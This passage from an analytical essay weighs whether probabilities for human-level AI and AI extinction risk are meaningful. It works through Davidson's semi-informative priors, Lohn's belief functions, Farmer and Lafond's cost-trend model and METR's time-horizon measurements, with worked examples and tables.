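The logarithmic score also penalizes estimates that are too low much more than estimates that are too high, and the penalty is infinite for giving a probability of zero to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this pushes estimates up. Suppose a forecaster finds it equally believable that a risk is one in a million or one in a hundred. Her best answer is the average, about 0.5%. That is correct by the ordinary rules of probability, but someone who hears only "0.5%" won't learn that she thought the risk might well be negligible.

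### From extinction to dates

Most forecasts of human-level AI give probabilities nowhere near 1%, so the problem with F and G hardly affects them. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 40% chance and only 30 happen, that is good evidence of overconfidence, because chance alone would produce so few only about one time in forty. The problem returns for very close dates, because we can't use a record on ordinary questions to decide whether to believe someone who gives human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving within the next month or someone who gives it one in ten thousand.

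The objection about reference classes carries over better, but it is weaker here than against forecasts of extinction. A forecast of extinction needs past cases of people building superintelligent AI and losing control of it. A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive can use other long-pursued technical goals as its reference class, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that choosing a class comes down to intuition. They also say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Human-level AI is probably harder to match with past cases than Greece leaving the euro, and easier than extinction. If several defensible classes give very different dates, a forecaster can still report a wide range.

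Despite their title, Narayanan and Kapoor think that predicting milestones in AI progress, such as scores on tests of AI or effects on the economy, is achievable and useful. They also think that success in predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. Human-level AI could be one of these milestones if people agreed on what it was. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but weren't impressed, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought exam results couldn't even show whether AI would replace workers.

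Kapoor and Narayanan have since made predictions of their own. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) with some of their best-known opponents, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The two sides agreed that AI would probably max out existing benchmarks by 2028. Kapoor and colleagues also expected AI systems to go on failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, unless a strong form of AGI arrived first.

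In a 2026 note, Narayanan made a bolder prediction: even if AI could do every well-defined task in most office jobs, there would be no sudden break in progress, because people would still have to do the work between the tasks. His evidence was that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies but has not made software engineers obsolete. He was arguing from a past case that is not especially close, and he said himself that it was a default expectation and no guarantee. A forecaster who gives dates for human-level AI could say the same about her reference class.

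By November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were treating the speed of AI progress as something to measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon automate AI research, but most tests of this use tasks whose results are easy to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models. Such results can count for or against a forecast, which makes it hard to maintain that AI forecasters have no evidence to use.

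### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for a usable probability is partly political. Someone who gives odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them, because people can ignore them. But a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, which in a liberal democracy shouldn't rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it must be able to give them a better reason than "a forecaster said 10%". Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers, companies or private individuals using forecasts, such as a student who picks a degree based on an AI timeline, because this doesn't impose the forecast on anyone else.

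Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that a government may sometimes restrict a technology because of harms that haven't happened yet, but that it then needs stronger reasons, particularly when less restrictive measures would work. By that standard, an AI timeline could be too weak to justify a ban but still good enough for deciding how much to spend on retraining workers.

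Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had written about policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", a word readers can interpret very differently. People can also interpret numbers very differently, at least in politics. Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

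Hickman also thinks that giving numbers helps people reason when there is no good reference class, because they have to say what would change their minds. She imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. Another person puts the two at 10% and 80%. When the attack happens, the first person raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand, and the second barely changes theirs.

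The first person's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of an attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the attack causes extinction already give a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of extinction, ten times the person's original figure. This supports Hickman in one way, since nobody would have spotted the contradiction if the person had just said "very unlikely". It also shows how easy it is to get tiny probabilities wrong, even in an example that a professional made up to defend them.

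Hickman's real example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and it happened on 24 February. *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and *Al Jazeera* ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" two weeks before it did. The forecasts were clearly more useful than the headlines. But the example doesn't show that anyone can forecast extinction or human-level AI, because it is a single case that she chose knowing how it ended, and it comes from geopolitics, where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works.

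Her argument that public numbers put reputations at stake is stronger. If AI progress keeps surprising someone, people should trust them less when they say AI is all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably agree, since they think skill at predicting AI milestones carries over to other milestones.

The lack of evidence also counts against confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by saying that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asked by how much. Several readers wondered how anyone could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. One of them agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is tiny, but asked whether they should also do some good if the risk is large.

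Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule for governments, but it doesn't affect how likely the event is. Someone who rejects every probability for human-level AI by 2035 as baseless can't then plan as though it won't arrive by 2035. Williams (2026) concedes this point in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, but he knows of no conclusive argument against it and thinks sceptics must allow that the other side may be right.

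### Assumptions about history

People on both sides hold firm views despite the thin evidence. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) say in *Making AI Inevitable* that the two sides disagree mainly about history and hardly at all about technical facts. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to arrive and change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics think that nobody can usefully make such forecasts or that people should concentrate on nearer ones.

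Fisher and Severini think that everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall. On the third, transformationalists can point to the long exponential growth of computing power, and skeptics to a study that found that the output of a given amount of research effort halves about every 13 years.

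Both people who predict accelerating progress and their critics have made wrong forecasts by extrapolating. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production doubled at regular intervals, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the spread of the internet. He expected the share of people online to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

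An S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential curve in its early stages. When an S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential it initially matched is only about 11% higher, a difference that noisy data can easily hide. The same measurements can therefore support both forecasts for years, and people choose between them on other grounds. Fisher and Severini worry that surveys of experts conceal this, because an average date looks like a scientific finding even if many of the experts based their dates on a belief in exponential progress.

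But they overstate the burden on the transformationalists, at least when it comes to dates. Human-level AI, in the sense of AI that can do the work, doesn't require a machine to really understand anything, and exponential progress only has to last long enough to reach it. Even if Modis is right about S-curves in general, human-level AI could arrive well before the current one levels off. Evidence can also help answer their question about the pace of innovation, since each year of data rules out some of the curves people have drawn.

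### Certainty, ignorance and a six-sided die

A single percentage doesn't show how much of it comes from evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

He explains why with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the others. The chance of rolling a star might be one in three, going by the sides you have seen. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls the one-sixth Belief, the share of the evidence in favour, and the four-sixths Plausibility, the share that the evidence against doesn't rule out. The gap between them is ignorance. If you had seen all six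 sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

The distinction matters most when someone combines several experts' opinions. Suppose one expert is 15% certain that a catastrophe will happen and another is 20% certain. Each might assign the remainder to "I don't know" or to "it won't happen". Lohn combines their opinions using two standard rules, both of which start by multiplying the experts' figures. If both experts assign the remainder to "it won't happen", they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert says yes and the other no. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the other weights so that they sum to 1.

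| What the experts mean by the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| "It won't happen" | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| "It won't happen" | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

So the same two percentages can produce a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on whether the experts mean the remainder as evidence against catastrophe or as "I don't know", which surveys don't usually ask. When both mean "I don't know", the combined Belief is higher than either expert's own, because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither adds any against it.

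The method has serious weaknesses, and Lohn admits several. The rules can give different answers, and sometimes paradoxical ones. They also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI forecasters mostly read the same papers (Lohn offers another rule for this case). Experts still have to make up the numbers, and turning those numbers back into a probability is awkward. Lohn leaves out the ignorance and compares only the evidence on each side, so an expert with 0.1% for catastrophe, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance gets a probability of 25%. Splitting the ignorance evenly would give nearly 50%.

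Someone who says there is hardly any evidence for or against human-level AI arriving by 2040 gives its arrival by then a low Belief and a high Plausibility. Lohn expects that honest answers about AI risk will often follow this pattern, and that the high Plausibility may alarm policymakers into doing more.

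## The view that reasoned probabilities are legitimate without experiments

People who defend probabilities for human-level AI mostly accept that nobody can test them by experiment, but they think the probabilities can still be legitimate. In their view, confidence should follow all the evidence a person has, including analogies and incomplete arguments that no journal would accept as proof. Bayes' rule describes how to do this. A person takes the odds they gave the claim before seeing the new evidence, known as the prior odds, and multiplies them by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

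Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then finds three unrelated hints, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each hint doubles her odds, so they become 8 to 9, or a 47% chance. None of the hints proves the claim, but she would be wrong to ignore them. If all three came from the same rumour, however, she should double the odds only once, which gives 18%.

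### Evidence a court would throw out

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, compared science to a court in a 2026 essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Courts make juries disregard good evidence, such as a defendant's shifty manner or rumours about where he was. Cotra thinks that science has similar rules and therefore reaches the truth more slowly than an ideal reasoner would. Her example is Svante Arrhenius, who in 1896 made the first estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. By her reckoning, scientists took about another eighty years to reach even a rough consensus. For most of that time, someone who read Arrhenius and took him half seriously would have been better informed than someone who waited for the consensus.

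But Henry Adams extrapolated from coal at about the same time, and anyone who took him half seriously was misled. Arrhenius also had some physics to work with, which AI forecasters don't. Even so, he badly misjudged the timing, expecting atmospheric carbon dioxide to take thousands of years to double.

Cotra doesn't want scientists to drop their strict rules. Researchers have biases and conflicts of interest, and it is easier to check whether they followed a published plan than whether they are honest. Strict rules also help people with different priors agree. If evidence is a thousand times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false, a person who started at 1% ends up at 91%, and one who started at 50% ends up at 99.9%. If it is only three times more likely, they end up at 3% and 75% and still disagree.

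She therefore had more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than most people who share her worries about AI do. She thinks that if governments could act on weaker evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful AI rules. But she fears that AI is changing too fast for scientists to develop a solid understanding of it in time, and that waiting for one could get people killed.

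Armstrong and Sotala's claim was about how confident people should be, and on that question the comparison with a court supports the Bayesians. A jury that acquits a man for lack of admissible evidence doesn't have to believe he is innocent. But the extra evidence Bayesians allow may be weak, and forecasters disagree about how much weight to give each piece.

### Who has to prove what

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky (2021) estimated when AI will be able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave this more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Many people first react to the idea that AI will transform the world this century by thinking it too wild to accept without very strong arguments, and Karnofsky admitted that he had reacted this way too.

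Karnofsky thinks the "too wild" reaction usually comes from a simple prior that makes the claim look improbable. For instance, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from the vast number of start-ups that weren't. He considered several priors that might count against his own view.

The most skeptical prior applies to Karnofsky's claim that this century has a 15–30% chance of being the most important in human history. If humans have existed for 50,000 centuries and will last as long again, any given century has a one in 100,000 chance. Karnofsky replied that most of those centuries had tiny populations and hardly any technological progress, and he thought one in 1,000 was more reasonable. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, by his colleague Tom Davidson (2021), uses a much less skeptical prior, based on little more than how long and how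 hard people have tried to build AGI.

Bayes's rule shows how much proof each prior demands, by giving the strength of evidence needed to get from the prior to Karnofsky's figure:

| Prior | Probability before the evidence | Karnofsky's figure | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important century, one in 100,000 | 0.001% | 15% | About 18,000 |
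| Most important century, one in 1,000 | 0.1% | 15% | About 180 |
| Davidson's, for AGI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | About 7 |
| Davidson's, for AGI by 2036 | 8% | 10% | About 1.3 |

So an argument about who bears the burden of proof is mostly an argument about priors. Karnofsky's reasons for preferring the gentler priors aren't conclusive. One objection is that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries. He answers that growth sped up over the longer run, and that one projection of this pattern has growth exploding between 2043 and 2065. He still thinks the objection is a good reason to doubt very early dates. He also discloses that Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run, produced several of the reports he relies on, including Davidson's.

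Others think the burden of proof has moved to the doubters. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that people are paying more and more for AI, and argues that very long timelines would require this growth to slow dramatically. Fast growth in sales is good evidence that AI is useful, but weaker evidence that it will soon do the work it can't do yet.

In contrast, a reader who replied to *The basic argument for AI safety* started from a prior of far less than 1% per decade for superintelligence, and saw little evidence to overcome it. That prior also needs justification. A court needs a burden of proof because it must reach a verdict even when the evidence is inconclusive, but a forecaster can report a probability such as 7% instead.

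### A probability from seventy years of failure

Davidson's prior shows how someone can get a probability from very little information. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, and has since received only yearly updates on the effort going into AI and on whether anyone has built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

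In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The method goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. The forecaster starts as though she had already seen one success and *b* failures. She therefore gives the first year a 1/(1+*b*) chance of success, and after *n* failed years she gives the next year a chance of 1/(1+*b*+*n*).

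Davidson's central choice was a first-year chance of 1 in 300, so *b* is 299. By the end of 2026, if AGI has not arrived, there will have been 70 failures, and the chance for 2027 will be 1 in 370. To find the chance that all of the next ten years fail, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

Almost everything cancels, leaving a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of success by the end of 2036. In general, the chance of success within *k* more years is *k*/(*b*+*n*+*k*).

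The number *b* has a simple meaning. Before any failures, the formula gives even odds of success within *b* years. Choosing 299 therefore means judging, in 1956, that AGI was as likely to come before 2255 as after it. Other choices give very different answers:

| Chance in the first year | Years to even odds, judged in 1956 | Chance by the end of 2036 | Chance by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
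| 1 in 2 | 1 | 12% | 25% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 8% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 6% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 | 2.6% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.9% | 2% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2,999 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The top row, Laplace's own rule, shows that an estimate can obey every law of probability and still be badly informed. In 1956, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. Davidson rejected it because ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly.

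Davidson chose 1 in 300 by looking at reference classes. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failed projects, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives roughly 1 in 300. Using famous mathematical conjectures as the reference class gave about 1 in 170. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three in either direction. That difference alone could change the 2.6% to anything from 1% to 6%.

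A trial can also be defined as a 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing used for the largest AI system, instead of a year. Under either definition, the coming decade contains far more trials than a typical past one. In 2021, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing. His overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

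This freedom worries some critics. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* compares such models to the forecasts politicians commission for railway projects, where adjusting the inputs can support any outcome. It advises ordinary readers to distrust predictive models that have no academic consensus behind them. That advice is sensible for railways, where readers can consult traffic experts. But Karnofsky points out that no established field of experts studies when transformative AI will come, so a consensus may take a long time to form. Davidson at least showed how much each choice matters and gave readers a tool for trying their own.

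A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model by the research group Epoch AI, objected that a "first trial" of building AGI makes no sense and that the prior is useless. Davidson answers that the trials are only a way to spread probability over time. He also tried a model in which AGI needs several steps in sequence. This model made success much less likely in the early years, but after about fifty years the two models' yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of each other.

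The model is useful mainly for correcting one common argument, that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed to build it for so long. With *b* at 299, seventy years of failure cut the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Anyone who gives a very low probability on these grounds must either have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries or have other evidence.

The model leaves out other evidence that most people have. The formula would give the same 2.6% if no computer had ever learned to play chess. Davidson thought in 2021 that this omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems were still far from AGI. He said in reply to readers of Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* that ruling out AGI before the end of 2028 would cut his 8% estimate to about 4%.

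Since then the evidence has moved the other way. In 2025 a randomised trial by METR found that AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When Cotra's colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their usual tasks without AI. Their reluctance is surprising given the earlier result, though it doesn't measure speed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that several new models in a row exceeded its author's expectations, and that the length of task AI can complete half the time doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025.

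Someone who starts with a 2.6% probability of AGI by 2036 must think the progress so far is about 37 times more likely if AGI arrives by then than if it doesn't, in order to reach 50%. Davidson's model doesn't show whether that ratio is reasonable.

### What judgement adds

Judgemental forecasters try to weigh such evidence without a formula. They break a question into parts, update their estimates often and average many people's answers. Philip Tetlock's tournaments on geopolitical questions made these methods famous.

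A forecaster considering human-level AI by 2036 might ask whether investment will keep growing, whether current methods would then be enough, and whether companies would then manage to make the systems reliable. If she gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones succeed, the overall probability is 51%. At 70% each it is 34%, and at 90% each it is 73%. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly, and the overall probability will be too low if she has overlooked another route to the same result. Still, two people who disagree about the overall probability can identify which step they disagree on.

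Cotra built a much more elaborate forecast of this kind, starting from the amount of computing the human brain does. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed how she had misjudged one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. That one mistake may have spoiled otherwise careful work. The commenter also raised the possibility that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer beforehand. If so, had Cotra used the right figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the result sounded reasonable again. Nobody can tell from the finished model which of these happened.

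According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, the average forecast on Metaculus went from AGI in about 50 years to AGI in about five, over just five years. Forecasters should change their minds when they see new evidence, but someone who can already tell that next year's evidence will make her expect AGI sooner should expect it sooner now. A long series of revisions in one direction suggests either that forecasters were repeatedly surprised or that they were too slow to learn from the evidence.

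Averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. Suppose a hundred forecasters share a bias of ten years, and each also errs by about 20 years in a random direction. Averaging their forecasts shrinks the random error to about two years, but the shared bias would remain ten years even with a thousand forecasters.

One reason to expect such a shared bias is selection in which arguments people discover and pass on. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gave this as one of his reasons for being uneasy about very high estimates of the risk from AI, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. The same could easily happen with timelines. If people who find early dates convincing spend years looking for more arguments, and people who don't find them convincing work on something else,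 there will be more good arguments for early dates whether or not those dates are right. Treating those arguments as independent would overstate the evidence for early dates.

The result also depends on the averaging method. Lohn cites a study of AI-induced extinction in which a sceptical group put the chance at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%. The ordinary average is about 12.6%. Many forecasters prefer to average the odds by multiplying them and taking the square root, which gives a probability of about 1.8%. The choice of method makes little difference when people broadly agree, but when they disagree this much, it can change the result more than adding another hundred forecasters would.

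### Acting on a wide range

Ord thinks the right response to so much disagreement is a wide spread of dates. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. A spread this wide is still informative, because it rules out planning for only one date.

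Some decisions are the same across a wide range of probabilities. Suppose an emergency plan for retraining workers would cost a government $20 million to draw up, and would save $5 billion if human-level AI arrived within ten years and nothing otherwise. On average, the plan pays for itself if the chance of arrival is above 0.4%. In Davidson's model, any first-year chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 gives a probability above that threshold. Ord's estimate is also above it, as is that of Kokotajlo, who gives even odds by 2030 of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the first-year chances in the table, only 1 in 3,000 gives a probability below the threshold.

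Now suppose the government could instead build the training colleges immediately, spending $1 billion to save the same $5 billion. Building would be worthwhile only if the chance of saving that money were above 20%. Every first-year chance in the table is too low to justify building now. Kokotajlo's forecast would justify it, and so would Ord's, which puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years alone at about 20%. The government therefore has to decide which forecast to trust.

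The case for the plan also depends on the $5 billion saving, which is another guess. If the plan would save only $500 million, the chance has to exceed 4% to justify the plan, and forecasters who choose different values of *b* will then disagree about the plan as well.

Ord faces a choice like this over whether to write another book. He thinks a book takes about five years to have much effect, so he estimates a 20% chance that it would come too late. A reader who replied to *Broad Timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. At those odds a book might still be worth writing, but quicker projects look much better. The same reader thought work aimed at early dates does more good anyway, partly because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less.

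*Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of PauseAI US, argues that most changes in timelines make no difference to someone with a strong enough plan. The group campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. A campaigner who already supports a pause may have no reason to care whether the median forecast is 2032 or 2038, but a government deciding whether to impose one would have to consider how likely the danger is and how soon it might come.

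## The view that AI progress can be forecast from measured trends

Davidson's prior makes almost no use of what AI systems can do. Other forecasters measure progress in those abilities, fit a trend and extend it, much as engineers have done with Moore's law since 1965. This partly answers the complaint that AI forecasters get no feedback, because anyone who predicts next year's measurement will learn next year how far off the prediction was. Many social scientists wait longer for feedback. A criminologist who predicts what a new sentencing law will do to crime over ten years must wait ten years, and then work out how much of the change the law caused.

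Moore's law is famous partly because it continued. To judge how far to trust a new trend, a forecaster needs to know how similar trends turned out, including those that did not continue.

### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For every possible starting date in the past, they used only the six most recent yearly costs up to that date to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

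Their method treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

In Farmer and Lafond's model, shocks have lasting effects. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive than expected, a forecaster using the model expects the price to stay 20% above its old path and fall from there at the usual rate. A forecaster who fits a straight line through the data expects the price to return to that line. Farmer and Lafond's model forecasts better on average, especially a few years ahead.

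To forecast τ years ahead, take the latest log cost and add τ times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. This can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks pile up, which adds τ to the variance of the error. The forecaster also has only an estimate of the drift, and any mistake in it counts again every year, which adds τ²/*m*. If *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, then

variance of the error = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

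This assumes that the forecaster knows *K*. If she estimates it from the same *m* changes, she should expect the squared error, divided by her estimate of *K*², to be (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) times as large. That doubles it when *m* is 5 but adds only about 7% when *m* is 33.

Squared errors in the real data were about twice what the formula implies, because shocks tend to come in runs, with one unusually good year following another. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with a single number for all 53 technologies. They chose the number to match the errors, so the average error should fit, but the correction also worked well at every range from one to twenty years ahead. At the longest ranges, progress was slightly slower than they forecast.

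The 13 technologies they dropped are a bigger worry for anyone applying this to AI. One of them was nuclear power, which became more expensive, and a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave it out. Experts got it wrong too. For several decades, their forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were about three times too low.

### Solar panels in 2030

Farmer and Lafond use the example of solar panels, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the logarithm of the price had fallen by about 0.10 a year, with shocks of about 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is that the logarithm falls by another 17 × 0.10 = 1.7. That multiplies the price by e^−1.7, or 0.18, and brings it to about 15 cents.

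The variance of the forecast error is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, which gives a standard deviation of 0.76. Correcting for runs of good and bad years raises the standard deviation to 1.03. For the price in 2030 to be at least as high as in 2013, the forecast would have to be too low by at least 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond give. Without the correction, it would be about 1%.

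The 95% range runs from about 2 cents to about $1.20. That is very wide, but an investor who knows this can plan for it. The range is based on thousands of past forecast errors, and few AI timelines come with a range based on a comparable record.

### From one hour to 27

AI has no obvious equivalent of cents per watt. The most influential substitute is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may spend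 only a few minutes on a task that takes people two hours.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth since 2024. A forecaster who wanted to know the figure for November 2026, 20 months later, could have used either rate:

| | Doublings in 20 months | Horizon in November 2026 |
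|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 2.9 | About 7 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 5 | 32 hours |
| METR's reported figure | 4.8 | Up to 27 hours |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the figure, which implies a doubling about every 4.2 months. The forecast from the faster rate was therefore nearly right, and the forecast from the slower rate was too low by a factor of almost four. But the forecaster had to choose between the two rates in March 2025, before this result. Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank when they used longer histories, which would have been a reason to choose the seven-month doubling time. For AI, the short recent history worked better, perhaps because the pace changed in 2024 and made the older data misleading.

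METR also changed the tasks, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. Few tasks were left that models couldn't do, so in January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more. That change alone cut METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, though the estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger set. The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks.

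The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times never moved by as much as 10%. If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, all the horizons are too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. If the factor grows with the length of the task, the doubling time changes. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

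Each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models had already passed the easy stretch by March 2025, so it can't explain why the time horizon has since doubled faster than every seven months. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that measures of AI, unlike thermometers, don't have units of constant size. If so, nobody can say whether AI itself is improving exponentially, though a forecast of METR's next figure can still be right or wrong.

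Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are a small test of trends against impressions. In January she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20, but she went higher because growth seemed to have sped up. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours. The February score was weak evidence of a change in the trend, because its 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, but she was also impressed by agents that had written a web browser and a compiler. November's 27 hours is far closer to her January forecast, though the new tasks may not be the kind she meant, and she doubted that METR could write tasks long enough to check her revised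 figure.

### How long is long enough?

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons isn't a forecast of human-level AI. Someone has to decide how long a horizon would be long enough. Suppose that growth continues from 27 hours, either at the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues now estimate or at the old rate of seven:

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at seven months each |
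|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | September 2029 | June 2032 |

Raising the requirement from a month to ten years multiplies it by 120, but delays the date by only two years at the current pace of growth and four at the earlier, slower pace. People who disagree widely about the requirement can therefore still agree that the date is near, though they all assume that growth will continue for years.

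They also assume that some horizon on METR's tasks would be enough, and METR is careful not to claim this. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Task lengths are based on how long the work takes someone new to the project, who would need longer than a colleague who knows it well. METR expects horizons on other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

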